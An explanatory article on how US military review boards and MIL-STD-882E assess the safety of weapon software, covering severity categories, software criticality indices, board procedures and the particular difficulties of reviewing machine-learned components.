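# Safety Review of Weapon Software That Uses Machine Learning

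## Weapon software safety and what is different about learned software

Weapon software safety is the branch of engineering that deals with accidents a weapon's software could cause or fail to prevent. Modern weapons depend on software to navigate, to keep a launcher from firing at the wrong moment and to arm a warhead. Before troops receive such a weapon, its engineers look for ways the software could accidentally hurt someone, and a review board independent of the program examines their evidence. Engineers developed these methods for software that programmers write line by line. The methods are less suited to learned components, meaning software whose behavior comes from training on data, such as a neural network that classifies images.

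The main American text is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, which sets out a common procedure for finding, rating and reducing hazards and formally accepting the remaining risk. The department's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010) gives managers and engineers guidance on the software part of that work. AOP-52 is NATO's guidance on designing and assessing safe software for munitions. MIL-STD-882E was amended in September 2023, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists the amended version, Change 1, as current. In his slides for an industry conference in October 2023, *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, the Navy engineer Christopher Green said that the standard still had no guidance on machine learning.

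### Mishaps, hazards and severity

Suppose soldiers reload a truck-mounted rocket launcher by hand, through a hatch at the rear. If the launcher fires while they are loading it, that is a mishap, which means an unplanned event that causes death, injury, damage or loss. The hazard is the condition that could lead to the mishap, in this case that the launcher will accept a fire command with the hatch open. A hazard can exist in a weapon for years without hurting anyone. The cause of this hazard might be that a programmer never wrote a check on the hatch sensor.

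Damage counts as a mishap only if it is unintended. Destroying the target a rocket's crew aimed at is not a mishap, but launching the rocket ten minutes early is one, even if it lands in an empty field and the only damage is a scorched truck.

Severity measures how bad the mishap could be, leaving aside how likely it is. The 2012 text of the Department of Defense standard has four categories:

| Category | Harm to people | Monetary loss |
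|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness costing one or more working days | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness costing no working days | Under $100,000 |

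Environmental damage also has its own scale. Any one kind of harm is enough to place a mishap in a category, so a launcher mishap that could kill the loaders is Catastrophic no matter how little the truck costs.

A safety-significant function is one whose failure could contribute to a mishap. On the launcher, the function that passes on the fire command is safety-significant. So is the function that reads the hatch sensor, because a wrong reading could let the command through. The function that logs fuel consumption probably is not, but engineers have to check before ruling it out.

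### Why software gets its own treatment

Engineers assess the risk of a hardware hazard by combining its severity with its probability. A latch spring weakens with use, and a manufacturer who has tested or sold enough springs can estimate how often one will break. Under MIL-STD-882E, such figures are generally preferable where they exist. The standard's lowest probability level for a hazard that is still present, "Improbable", generally means less than one chance in a million.

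Engineers have no such record for software. A program does not weaken with use, and the copy in the thousandth launcher is identical to the copy in the first. *Dependable Systems* (2025), a set of course slides from NC State University, puts it more bluntly: "Software doesn't wear out. It's already broken." The defects are there from the start but cause failures only in certain circumstances. Sometimes the trigger is a bad input, such as a shorted hatch sensor that reads "closed" when the hatch is open. In other cases every input is correct but the designers never considered the situation, such as a soldier opening the hatch half a second after the fire command, when the program has already finished its check.

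Some standard remedies for hardware failures therefore do little for software. A second computer running the same program will make the same mistake at the same moment. A clean record also proves little, because the combination of circumstances that triggers a fault may not have come up yet. According to the Department of Defense standard, the probability that a single software function will fail is difficult to determine at best and cannot be based on historical data, so the standard does not rely on severity and probability alone for software. Engineers consider severity together with the degree of control the software has over the hardware, and the resulting rating determines how much analysis and testing they must do.

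Software safety work has two aims, according to the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018). The first is to build the software rigorously enough that people can have confidence in it. The second is to write safety requirements that address the specific ways software could cause the system's known hazards.

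The Department of Defense handbook attributes software's part in accidents to specification errors, design flaws and safety requirements that nobody wrote at the start. Its appendix of accidents and failures describes a missile that fired incorrectly after an invalid setup sequence, and software that overrode an operator's choice of which weapon to release. Specifications, designs and lists of requirements are all documents, so somebody can read them, notice that a rule is wrong or missing, and compare them with the code.

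### How a learned component is made

Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, distinguish machine learning from older "handcrafted" systems, in which programmers turn an expert's knowledge into a long series of rules. Their example is software that must tell a church steeple, a hospital tower and a ballistic missile launcher apart. A programmer would need to write rules about outlines, angles and shadows, and would soon find steeples that break them, whereas a neural network doesn't require handwritten rules.

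To the computer an image is a grid of numbers, one or more for the brightness of each point. The network is a long calculation on those numbers, arranged in layers of small units. In a common design, each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of stored numbers, adds up the results and passes the total on if it is positive:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, and the w's and b are the stored numbers, called the network's weights (strictly, b is a "bias", but engineers usually count it as a weight). One layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. The last layer produces a score for each category, scaled so that the scores add up to one, for example 0.7 for steeple, 0.1 for hospital tower and 0.2 for missile launcher. Networks for images commonly have millions of weights.

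At the start of training the weights are random and the scores are worthless. The developers collect a large set of images and people label each one with the correct category. A training program then runs an image through the network and calculates a penalty, or loss, from the score p that the correct category received. A common choice is L = −ln p. If the picture shows a missile launcher and that category scored 0.2, the loss is about 1.6; at a score of 0.9 it would be about 0.1. The program next works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

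w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this over the whole set of images, usually many times, until the scores on a separate batch of labeled images stop improving.

The finished product is a file of weights and a fairly short program that multiplies, adds and compares. Nothing in the program's code is specific to launch rails or spires. With different weights, the same code could pick out work shoes for an online shop, a harmless use that Nagy and Miller compare with the military one. They note that 90 percent accuracy would be a fine result for shoes but alarming for missile targets. What the network has learned about the appearance of a launcher is spread across the weights, and a single weight seldom means anything on its own. Reading the code therefore tells a reviewer little beyond whether the arithmetic is right.

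On a plain reading of the Department of Defense standard, a learned component's weights count as software for safety purposes, because its definition of software includes computer data as well as instructions. The standard therefore applies to learned components, even though no one wrote the weights, which are their most important part.

### Frozen, retrained and still learning

Learned software stays fixed most of the time, though people often speak of it as if it were always changing. The safety questions depend heavily on when its weights can change.

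The developers of a frozen network fix its weights before fielding, and nothing in the field alters them. The same image will therefore produce the same scores every time, apart from small rounding differences between processors. Some official language obscures this repeatability. Green quotes the cover letter of a January 2021 draft revision of MIL-STD-882E, whose drafters wrote that software hazard analysis had for years assumed deterministic software and that this was "no longer the case". Green's own list of challenges includes the statement that AI systems learn and change during operation. That accurately describes a network that learns in use, but the difficulty with a frozen network is that nobody can predict from its weights how it will score an image that no one has yet run through it.

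Freezing a model also has a drawback. Kroll and Berzins (2022) write in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School study for the Navy, that "models are static, but the world changes". An adversary may field a new vehicle that appears in none of the training images. Or the Navy may test a targeting system on land in a temperate zone and then use it near a desert, where dust clouds that were rare in testing are common.

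Retraining between missions, though the obvious solution, produces a network that the earlier tests did not cover. When programmers repair ordinary software, they may change a dozen lines, and a reviewer can trace what those lines affect. Retraining can change every weight at once, so a network updated to recognize one new vehicle may also behave differently on unrelated images. The update could also be corrupted during download. Nagy and Miller imagine a ship's crew downloading new training data for a weapon already on board over a connection that keeps dropping. The checksums that should reveal a corrupted file are missing, and the crew believes the download succeeded. The weapon might now malfunction, but the likelihood and consequences are unknown, and the crew has no way to check.

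A network that learns in use changes its own weights during operation. This kind of network is the hardest to reconcile with safety review, because risk acceptance, the formal decision to field a system with a known remaining risk, applies to a recorded configuration. After the first update in the field, the system no longer matches that configuration. An enemy who can influence what the sensors pick up would also have some influence over the training.

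### The missing specification

Even with a frozen network, the most manageable of these arrangements, the reviewer lacks a specification, the document that software safety work normally starts from. Kroll and Berzins explain the problem using two standard terms. Verification compares a system's actual behavior with its specification. Validation establishes that the specification captures what the system's stakeholders want. A specification can list which outputs should follow from which inputs, or set out the rules and methods the program must use.

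The launcher's specification might require the software to ignore any fire command while the hatch sensor reads open. A reviewer can find the code that carries out this rule and test it with the hatch open, closed and moving. The reviewer can also dispute the rule itself and ask what should happen if the sensor fails.

Suppose the designers add a camera and a network that blocks firing whenever a person is standing behind the tube. They can set a goal, such as detecting 99 percent of people, but they cannot describe what a person looks like as a grid of brightness values, which is why they chose a network. Several thousand images labeled "person" or "no person" replace the missing description. Kroll and Berzins call this kind of specification implicit, or inductively defined, because the developers set it by choosing the data and the training objective. The objective demands only a low loss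 and leaves open how the network should behave in any given situation. Kroll and Berzins ask what the network can be verified against without an explicit specification.

A careful reader can notice a gap in a written requirement, but a gap in training data is harder to spot among thousands of pictures. If all the images come from a training ground in summer, they contain nothing about a soldier in snow camouflage, yet the network will still return a confident-looking score for that soldier. A classifier built to choose among a fixed set of categories has a similar weakness when it encounters something outside them. Kroll and Berzins argue that it must fail unless one category means "none of the above" and the method gives that answer special support. Even then, it is hard to put a limit on how often "none of the above" will be wrong.

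Data can also contain patterns that nobody intended the model to learn. Kroll and Berzins cite studies that claimed to identify criminals from their faces. The images of "criminals" were often mugshots and the others came from more natural settings, so the models could separate the two groups by pose, clothing or background. On the launcher, if most of the "person" images happened to show an open hatch, the network might learn to detect open hatches instead of people. It would still do well in testing unless the tests included a person with a closed hatch.

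Kroll and Berzins think a classifier's performance has to be judged in the aggregate, because developers cannot correct a single wrong answer with a local fix as they would in ordinary code. But an overall error rate on test images, used the way an engineer uses the breakage rate of springs, can miss serious failures. Suppose a system identifies aircraft parts, and 95 of every 100 come from airplanes and the rest from helicopters. It could get every helicopter part wrong and still score 95 percent. Only someone who knows enough about aircraft to count the helicopter parts separately would notice. Berzins (2021), in *Weapons Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology*, adds that ordinary risk analysis implicitly assumes the probability of an unwanted event stays constant over time. That assumption is wrong for a navy, because hostile action is far more likely in war than in peace.

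Handwritten specifications have gaps too, as the half-second hatch problem shows. Kroll and Berzins largely accept that such problems are not unique to machine learning. They argue that every system rests on a simplified model of the world and will eventually meet something its designers did not foresee. They even find one advantage in systems built from data. Verification is harder, but validation can be easier to work on, because reviewers can inspect the choices about what data to collect and how to label it, whereas a programmer's assumptions can be buried in the design. These points count against treating ordinary code as fully understood, but they do not give the reviewer of a learned component anything to compare its behavior with, and the existing methods consist mostly of that comparison.

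Developers can partly avoid the problem by specifying limits instead of behavior. They would define a region within which the network may produce any output, then show that everything inside the region is safe. Kroll and Berzins consider this promising but note that such a proof depends on assumptions about the operating conditions that are difficult to validate. Those assumptions may well hold in a factory, but an adversary in combat has good reason to break them.

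## The US review boards and their powers

The Navy's review board grew out of two fires aboard aircraft carriers, which the Navy fuze engineer Gabriel Soto recounts in slides for a 2011 fuze conference. On October 26, 1966, a magnesium flare ignited in a locker below the flight deck of USS Oriskany. A seaman threw the burning flare back among the others instead of overboard, and the fire spread through five decks and killed 44 people. On July 29, 1967, a Zuni rocket fired accidentally from an aircraft on USS Forrestal. Two teams had each bypassed one of the rocket's safeties, and each thought the other safety would still work. The rocket crossed the deck, struck another plane and ignited its fuel. Ninety seconds later a 1,000-pound bomb exploded, and burning fuel ran down through the ruptured deck. The fire killed 134 people.

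The Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board dates to 1967, according to Smith's *Independent Safety Review Boards* (2015), a guide for programs that must appear before such a board. The Ordnance Safety & Security Activity, which chairs the board, gives 1968 in its conference slides, *Weapons Systems and Explosives Safety in a Joint Warfighting Environment* (2005). A third carrier fire followed in January 1969, when exhaust from an engine starter heated a Zuni warhead until it exploded, and 28 people died. Soto traces the Navy's wider ordnance safety program, including its fuze design standards, to all three fires.

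### A weapon goes through a Navy review

Suppose the Marine Corps wants to carry the truck-mounted rocket launcher from the previous section aboard ship. The launcher's rockets have a new fuze, and its designers have added the camera and neural network that block firing when someone is standing behind the tube.

The program manager, who is responsible for developing and buying the launcher, will meet the board more than once. According to the Ordnance Safety & Security Activity, the board holds its reviews before the main design reviews, before developmental and operational tests, and around production and deployment. A product improvement or a mishap can trigger another review. The board's members come from the fleet, the Naval Safety Center, the Navy's bomb disposal specialists, its environmental health center, and the commands that buy ships, aircraft and Marine Corps equipment.

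Before each review, the program submits a technical data package containing its safety analyses and the evidence for them. Smith advises programs to state exactly what decision they want, include a matrix showing where the package meets each requirement, and concentrate on unresolved problems. The open trouble reports on the launcher's software belong in the package, with an assessment of the risk each poses. Smith also warns against handing the board a disc of badly organized files.

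Two panels that the board set up in the late 1980s do most of the detailed technical review, and the program should meet with them before it goes to the full board. The software panel examines the analysis and testing of safety-critical software, firmware, and similar devices. For the launcher, it would examine, among other things, the code that passes on the fire command, the check on the hatch sensor, and the camera network. The fuze panel examines fuzes, safe-and-arm devices (which prevent detonation until the intended launch conditions have occurred), and initiators, which start the explosion.

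Soto describes the fuze panel's procedure. Its members are typically government employees from Navy laboratories, and they want the data package 21 days before the meeting. The package must include drawings and circuit diagrams, a list of every energy source and explosive in the design, and a description of the conditions the fuze will meet from the factory to its last day in service. It must also include an independently checked fault tree, a diagram that works backward from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The panel spends four to six hours with the program, then two or more hours deliberating. It then briefs the program on its draft findings, which become final only when the full board accepts them.

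A finding is a written point that the program has to answer. The software panel might write, for instance, that the program has not shown what happens if a soldier opens the launcher's hatch half a second after the fire command. The program replies with what it has done or plans to do. To close a finding from the fuze panel, the program must submit its justification in writing or present it at a formal review, because the panel does not close findings at informal meetings. Smith tells programs to keep their own record of each finding, including every request to close it and the board's response.

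When a design does not meet a requirement and the program does not want to change the design, Soto gives two options. The panel may decide that the design meets the requirement's intent, in which case it counts as compliant. Otherwise, the program must identify the hazard that the departure creates, quantify the risk, consider ways to reduce it and have someone at the right level accept the remaining risk. The second option applies to a fuze that arms so close to the launcher that the probability of fragments endangering the crew is above one in 10,000.

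The board's decision applies to a stated purpose, so the findings that matter depend on what the program plans to do next. For a firing test on a desert range, the board needs to know that the rocket will not fire or arm early and that people are far enough away. Taking the launcher aboard ship raises other questions, such as whether the ship's radar could set off a rocket. Smith's guide has no universal list of findings to close before each step, and a program that wants one for its own weapon has to work it out with the board.

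Some weapons that were acceptable on land have been restricted aboard ships. When USS Dwight D. Eisenhower carried 53 Army helicopters in September 1994, the Army could not bring its thermite grenades aboard because there were too many for the locker from which the crew could jettison them. The Navy also refused to authorize "hot tube loading", a reloading practice, for the Army's 2.75-inch rockets. In the fall of 2001, however, Army special operations forces aboard USS Kitty Hawk received a waiver for the same practice and another for ordnance without thermal protection. The Ordnance Safety & Security Activity presents both cases as examples of problems caused by services designing weapons separately, but they also show how much a safety restriction can depend on the urgency of the operation.

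### Concurrence is not risk acceptance

The Navy board either concurs with a design or does not, and it makes recommendations. It does not perform risk acceptance. That falls to the officials responsible for delivering the weapon, at a level that depends on the risk. The Ordnance Safety & Security Activity's 2005 slides assign the MIL-STD-882E risk levels as follows:

| Risk level | Who accepts it for the Navy |
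|---|---|
| High | The Assistant Secretary of the Navy for research, development and acquisition |
| Serious | The program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs |
| Moderate or low | The program manager |

The board gives its view on the assessment of any hazard that the program cannot eliminate. That assessment determines who can accept the risk. If the launcher program rates a hazard as moderate, its own manager, who also has a schedule to meet, can accept the risk. If the rating is serious, the decision moves to someone with less at stake in the launcher.

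So a program can proceed with an open finding if it describes the hazard and estimates the risk in writing, and the appropriate official signs to accept that risk. Nonconcurrence does not cancel the program, but it gives that official a written objection from independent experts. The objection may be enough to stop a weapon in a weak program, though an official who badly wants the weapon can still sign.

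### The Army's boards and materiel release

The Army divides safety review among several bodies. Its Fuze Safety Review Board certifies fuze designs, and its Ignition System Safety Review Board does the same for the systems that ignite rocket motors. Their certificates go into a much larger file for materiel release, the process in which the Army certifies that equipment is safe, suitable and supportable before issuing it to troops.

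*Application of Traditional Materiel Release Process to DoD Ethical Principles of AI* (Werner, 2023) lists what goes into that file. The safety part alone has 15 kinds of document, though few weapons would need all of them, since one is a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For the launcher, the important ones would include a safety certification with its data package, a safety confirmation from the Army's evaluators, the signed mishap risk acceptance and a map of the danger zone around the weapon. Software is covered in other parts of the file, by a quality statement under suitability and a statement under supportability about who will maintain the software.

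The Army requires materiel release before fielding a system, so a missing document can hold up a weapon even when nobody has objected to its design. The release covers only the intended use, and Werner writes that using a system outside those bounds would be cause for a new evaluation. This rule is easy to apply to a launcher moved from a truck to a boat, but harder to apply to a learned component whose surroundings have changed but whose official purpose has not.

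### The Air Force board

The Air Force's Non-Nuclear Munitions Safety Board is slightly older than the Navy's. It began as a safety group in September 1965, four months after a disaster at Bien Hoa Air Base in South Vietnam. A March 2023 instruction, amended by a November 2025 memorandum, sets out the board's current rules (Department of the Air Force, 2025).

Fourteen commands and agencies each have one vote on the board, and seven members make a quorum. The chair comes from the Air Force Safety Center, holds at least the rank of colonel or its civilian equivalent, and votes only to break a tie. Members who lose a vote can attach a minority report to the minutes. Any member who says there was too little time to study a weapon can have it removed from the agenda, which can cause a long delay because the board normally meets three times a year.

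The board's responsibilities include seekers, guidance and control logic, and any component that detects a target and signals the warhead to detonate, so they clearly cover a learned component in a bomb's seeker. The board usually does not review a ground-launched drone unless the drone is meant to deliver munitions or has a rocket-assisted launch.

The Air Force board has more direct control over testing than the Navy board does, as the Navy slides describe it. A program generally needs the Air Force board's approval before it tests a munition. The exceptions are when the munition does not fly attached to an Air Force aircraft, when the Air Force has already certified it and approved the aircraft and the conditions, or when it is completely inert and stays attached throughout the test. In extraordinary circumstances, the members can approve a flight test individually without meeting, but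 they must all agree.

The board only recommends whether to field a munition, and the Air Force's Chief of Safety decides. No new munition may enter the inventory without the chief's certification, even if another service or a foreign government has already approved it. The board will not recommend certification for operational use until the manuals are available to users, the Safety Center has certified the munition against hazards from radio and radar emissions, and the program has closed every action the board assigned. The chief can refuse a certification the board recommended or reject its advice not to certify.

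Here too, commanders may "proceed at risk" while the chief's decision is pending, and the board's signed minutes count as interim certification. If the board has been unable to reduce a hazard to an acceptable level, the program must take the board's risk assessment to the appropriate acceptance authority, much as in the Navy.

The November 2025 memorandum gave the board exclusive authority to assign hazard probabilities for the munition itself, whatever precautions exist elsewhere in the system. A program could argue that an aircrew procedure made a mishap less likely, but could not use it to lower the board's figure for how often the bomb would malfunction. The memorandum also required a safety analysis of inadvertent warhead detonation for every Air Force munition under the board, and created a faster route for urgent needs. It was valid for at most a year, so since November 13, 2026,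 these changes have applied only if the Air Force has added them to the instruction or reissued them. The older requirement for the chief's certification does not depend on the memorandum.

### One set of findings for joint weapons

If the Army also adopts the Marine Corps launcher, the program could face several boards with different demands. The Department of Defense's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014), or DoD Manual 5000.69, requires a joint review for weapons that two or more parts of the department will use. The Navy and Air Force boards take part, as do the Army Weapon System Safety Review Board and a separate Air Force board for directed-energy weapons such as lasers. The services' software panels also meet jointly as the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities, whose 2018 guide to software safety tasks was mentioned in the previous section. A second joint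 group covers fuzes and ignition systems.

The program sends its safety data package at least 45 days before a meeting and its slides two weeks before. The Department of Defense's *DoD Safety Data Package Preparation Guide* describes the package as a detailed safety study that the program uses to obtain a decision from the boards. The program nominally has two hours to present it. The boards provide draft findings the same day and later issue a final version signed jointly by their chairs or representatives. The joint findings record any position that only one service holds. The Air Force board reserves the right to deliberate on its own.

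When the boards disagree, the coordinator from the lead service first asks them to settle the matter among themselves. The program manager can then request a meeting of their chairs. If that fails, each chair describes the risk of leaving the finding unresolved and any limits this would place on the weapon's use. The program manager takes these statements to the risk acceptance authority in each affected service. If those authorities accept the risk, the manager records the restrictions, such as limits on storing rockets aboard a particular class of ship, and sends copies to the boards.

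Department of Defense policy gives the boards no joint veto, but a program cannot easily pick the most lenient board because each service involved has to make its own risk acceptance decision. The funding arrangement is weaker. The program manager has to budget for the reviewers' labor and travel where required, so the boards can depend on the programs they examine for their expenses. Under the manual, the boards still decide their own findings, but a program with a small safety budget has a reason to want fewer meetings.

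A software update that might affect safety requires another joint review, limited to the changed component and anything whose safety the change affects. This limit makes sense for a small repair to the hatch check, but when a network is retrained, the changed component is the whole network. The program must give the software's version number when it requests a review, so the boards can at least tell which network they are judging.

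The 2018 amendment to the manual only moved responsibility for it to another office. Two documents that the manual relies on have changed more recently. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records that on January 15, 2026, the department replaced the process for stating what new weapons must do. The manual uses the old process to get joint safety requirements into a weapon's founding documents. On April 8, the department amended the acquisition instruction that the manual cites for risk acceptance. These changes do not abolish the joint review, but a program should check the level of signature it needs against the amended instruction rather than a 2014 reference.

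### What the boards have to go on for learned components

The boards have broad authority to examine learned components, but there is little public guidance on how they should do it. In 2021 Nagy and Miller estimated the size of the task for the Navy's safety office. They counted 31 possible root causes of failure in AI systems, such as mislabeled training data or operators who trust the system too much, and at least 15 weapon functions that such a failure could affect, which gives at least 465 combinations to assess. They propose involving people in the function so that it no longer receives the most critical rating. Their paper is Navy research and does not state official policy. Kroll and Berzins also wrote their study for the Navy.

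The Army had reached a similar stage by September 2023. Werner, of the Army's Armaments Center, listed problems that AI posed for materiel release, including continuous learning, configuration tracking and the need for new ways to certify training data. The center had drawn up a roadmap of more than 100 initiatives. Two companies had received six-month contracts to develop ways of measuring the quality of data and models, one by documenting them in standard forms and the other by calculating scores.

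Werner is fairly optimistic about the existing process. Materiel release already requires reports on reliability, safety and performance in operational tests, and Werner argues that testers would notice a biased system there as they would any other failure. This is plausible for failures that appear under test conditions, but less reassuring for cases nobody thought to include, such as the soldier in snow camouflage. That is presumably why the roadmap puts so much weight on data.

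The Department of Defense has since published some guidance of its own. The change log lists a February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems. Boards also consider evidence from other sources, and a testing guidebook does not set out when a board should concur. The department's system safety web page also offers a guide to safety principles for unmanned systems, intended partly to support the services' safety reviews. According to the same page, system safety engineering must develop further to deal with autonomous systems and AI.

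Without agreed criteria, a panel can still write a finding about the launcher's camera network, for example that the program has not shown how often the network will miss a person behind the tube. The program may be unable to close that finding. The usual alternative is for an official to accept the risk, but someone has to estimate it first. That is also difficult, because an overall score on test images is a poor estimate of how the network will perform on a crowded deck at night.

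## How the software criticality index is calculated

Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers find a software function's criticality index by looking up its severity and degree of control in a table. The index runs from 1 (most critical) to 5 and sets the function's level of rigor, which is the minimum analysis and testing the program must do.

Programs have little choice but to use the method. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) cites a department instruction that requires a program's lead systems engineer to apply MIL-STD-882E. A contract can omit the standard's optional tasks but not the software method, which is part of the general requirements that apply whenever a contract invokes the standard.

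*MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012) divides the work into four steps. Engineers first assess the risk that an identified hazard poses to the whole system. Next, they determine how much control the software has over that hazard. They combine this degree of control with the hazard's severity to find the index and the tasks it requires. Finally, they check whether the program has completed those tasks and, if it has, use the results to reassess the hazard.

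### Severity of each failure

Engineers use the same four severity categories for software as for hardware: Catastrophic (1), Critical (2), Marginal (3) and Negligible (4). Environmental damage is Catastrophic if it is significant and irreversible, Critical if significant but reversible, Marginal if moderate and reversible, and Negligible if minimal. A function is "safety-critical" if the resulting mishap would be Catastrophic or Critical, and "safety-related" if it would be Marginal or Negligible.

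Before assigning a severity, engineers have to decide what counts as one function. Whitford's *MIL-STD-882E Software System Safety Tutorial* (2015) recommends naming each function with a verb and a noun. "Arm the missile booster" is about the right size. "Perform a Standard Missile engagement" is too broad for one analysis, and "close the K1 relay" would split the analysis into too many pieces.

The engineers then consider how the function could fail. Whitford lists nine ways, taken from a Navy handbook. The function might not operate, might operate incorrectly, inadvertently, too early or too late, or might be impossible to stop. It might also receive bad data, send bad data or have to work with conflicting data. Severity can differ between these failures, but it is most often Catastrophic for the weapon and combat systems Whitford works on. Differences in the index between weapon functions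 therefore come mostly from the control category.

### The five software control categories

The Department of Defense standard defines the categories by what else, if anything, could prevent a mishap when the software goes wrong:

| Category | Name | Defining conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | The software controls potentially hazardous hardware, and nobody and nothing else has a planned, safe way to detect a problem and intervene before a mishap. |
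| 2 | Semi-autonomous | The software controls such hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to detect a problem and intervene. Alternatively, it displays information that an operator must act on immediately, in a set way, to control a mishap or hazard. |
| 3 | Redundant fault tolerant | The software issues a command that a person or another system must complete, and redundant, independent mechanisms cover every defined hazardous condition. Alternatively, it produces safety-critical information for critical decisions, with several such mechanisms in place. |
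| 4 | Influential | The software produces safety-related information that an operator uses in making decisions, but the operator does not have to act to avoid a mishap. |
| 5 | No safety impact | The software has no control over safety-significant hardware and neither provides nor carries safety-significant or time-sensitive information. |

"Autonomous" has a narrower meaning here than in most discussions of weapons. A ten-line program that fires a charge when a timer runs out is in category 1 if nothing can stop it, while a complex planning program that only advises an operator might be in category 4.

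The definitions also consider complexity, as well as control. A note to category 1 includes complex software with interacting parallel processors and time-critical functions, while a note to category 2 describes moderately complex software with no parallel processing or few interfaces. An engineer could use these notes to argue for a stricter rating because a function is complicated, even if an independent mechanism could stop it. The standard also does not define "control entity", its term for whatever intervenes or completes a command. The notes and the missing definition both leave room for disagreement over how to rate learned functions.

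A program has to justify any claim that a separate safeguard will catch a failure. For category 2, Whitford recommends that the program document how it will detect each failure and which independent mechanism will control the resulting hazard. For category 3, the program should identify the redundancies and explain how they control each type of safety-significant failure. A general statement that the crew will be watching would not be enough for either category.

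### From the matrix to the workload

The software safety criticality matrix combines the two ratings. The numbers in its cells are the software criticality indices:

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
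| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index has a minimum set of tasks:

| Index | Required work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Analyze requirements, architecture, design and code, and conduct in-depth safety-specific testing. |
| 2 | Analyze requirements, architecture and design, and conduct in-depth safety-specific testing. |
| 3 | Analyze requirements and architecture, and conduct in-depth safety-specific testing. |
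| 4 | Conduct safety-specific testing. |
| 5 | No safety-specific work, once safety engineers have assessed the function as having no safety role. |

Architecture here means how the software is divided into components and how they communicate, and design means how each component works inside. In-depth testing goes beyond checking that the software meets its ordinary requirements, for instance by feeding it faults and values at the edge of the permitted range. Only an index of 1 requires code-level analysis, which is a safety examination of the source code.

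Two cells of the matrix, those for category 4 under Catastrophic and Critical, are hard to reconcile with the definitions. Category 4 is for "safety-related" information, and the standard uses that term only for Marginal and Negligible mishaps. On Whitford's reading, which limits category 4 to those mishaps, information that could contribute to a death would belong in category 2 or 3 and usually require more work.

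The matrix looks like the one engineers use for hardware risk, but the index determines how much analysis and testing the software needs and does not measure risk. A low index number requires more of this work, but it does not mean that the design is unacceptable. To raise the number, the program has to change the design so that the possible mishap is less severe or the software has less control. Completing the analysis and testing does not raise it. A service can approve a different matrix, but the standard's guidance is that the replacement should require at least as much work as the original.

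### Why the method leaves out failure probability

On the standard's example scale for hardware, a Catastrophic mishap with a probability of one in 1,000 or more is a High risk. The risk is Serious if the probability is lower than that but at least one in a million, and Medium if it is below one in a million. It is never Low unless the program eliminates the hazard.

A software function has no historical failure rate to place on this scale, and estimating one by testing would take an enormous number of trials. Suppose a function has a probability p of failing on any launch, and each launch is an independent and realistic trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n launches is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that p is below a given value, a tester needs this chance to be at most 0.05 when p equals that value, which requires roughly n = 3/p launches. Showing that failures are rarer than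 one in a million would therefore take about three million launches without a failure. Any change to the software would cast doubt on the result.

Even a large test program covers only a small part of what software can do. Whitford quotes an interview with Watts Humphrey, an authority on software quality, who had asked Microsoft's Windows staff what share of the possibilities their tests covered. They guessed about 1 percent. Humphrey thought the true figure was several orders of magnitude lower.

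The tasks the standard requires should increase confidence in the software and may make a mishap less likely, but they do not measure its failure rate. The standard does not show that a function with an index of 1 will be safe enough after code-level analysis. The argument for the tasks is that careful people who examine the requirements, design and code will find most of the serious mistakes.

An official who has to accept the remaining risk still needs a risk level. A non-mandatory appendix to the standard gives example criteria for defects that appear in normal operation or under plausible abnormal conditions. Engineers count the independent interlocks (devices that block an action until some condition is met) or human actions that remain to prevent the defect from causing a Catastrophic or Critical mishap. The risk is High with none left, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with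 three. Counting is much easier than estimating probability, but it doesn't account for how reliable each interlock is.

### When the program leaves tasks undone

If a program does not complete the required tasks, the standard automatically rates the software's contribution to system risk as High for an index of 1, Serious for 2, Medium for 3 and Low for 4. The same rule applies if nobody specified the tasks, so a program cannot avoid the rating by leaving them out of the contract.

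The program manager must receive this rating and document a decision either to pay for the missing work or to prepare a formal risk assessment and ask the appropriate authority to accept the risk. The program must also record the contribution to risk in its hazard tracking system, which both the contractor and the government can see. Before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk, a representative of the weapon's users must formally concur. For a Navy weapon, skipping code-level analysis on a function with an index of 1 could therefore send the decision to an assistant secretary, even if nobody has found a defect.

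This rule gives managers a good reason to finish the work, but according to Whitford (2015), in *Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment*, programs often assign the index, label the relevant requirements as safety requirements and then do no more than test them. At best, this provides the evidence expected for an index of 3. Any functions with an index of 1 or 2 still carry a High or Serious risk that someone has to document and accept. Whitford, a consultant at Booz Allen Hamilton, gives no figures for how common this is.

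### A worked example: the arming command

Suppose the rocket on the truck-mounted launcher carries a small computer with a function called "arm the warhead", whose rules programmers wrote by hand. The function reads an accelerometer, calculates how far the rocket has traveled and sends the arming command once the rocket is well clear of the truck. In the first version of the design, the command operates the arming switch directly. Real fuze rules would not allow this, but it is a simple starting point.

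The worst failure is inadvertent operation. If the function arms a warhead while soldiers are loading the rocket, a later jolt or stray signal could set it off and kill them, so the severity is Catastrophic. The command takes effect within milliseconds and nothing is in place to stop it, which puts the function in category 1. In the matrix, Catastrophic severity and category 1 give an index of 1.

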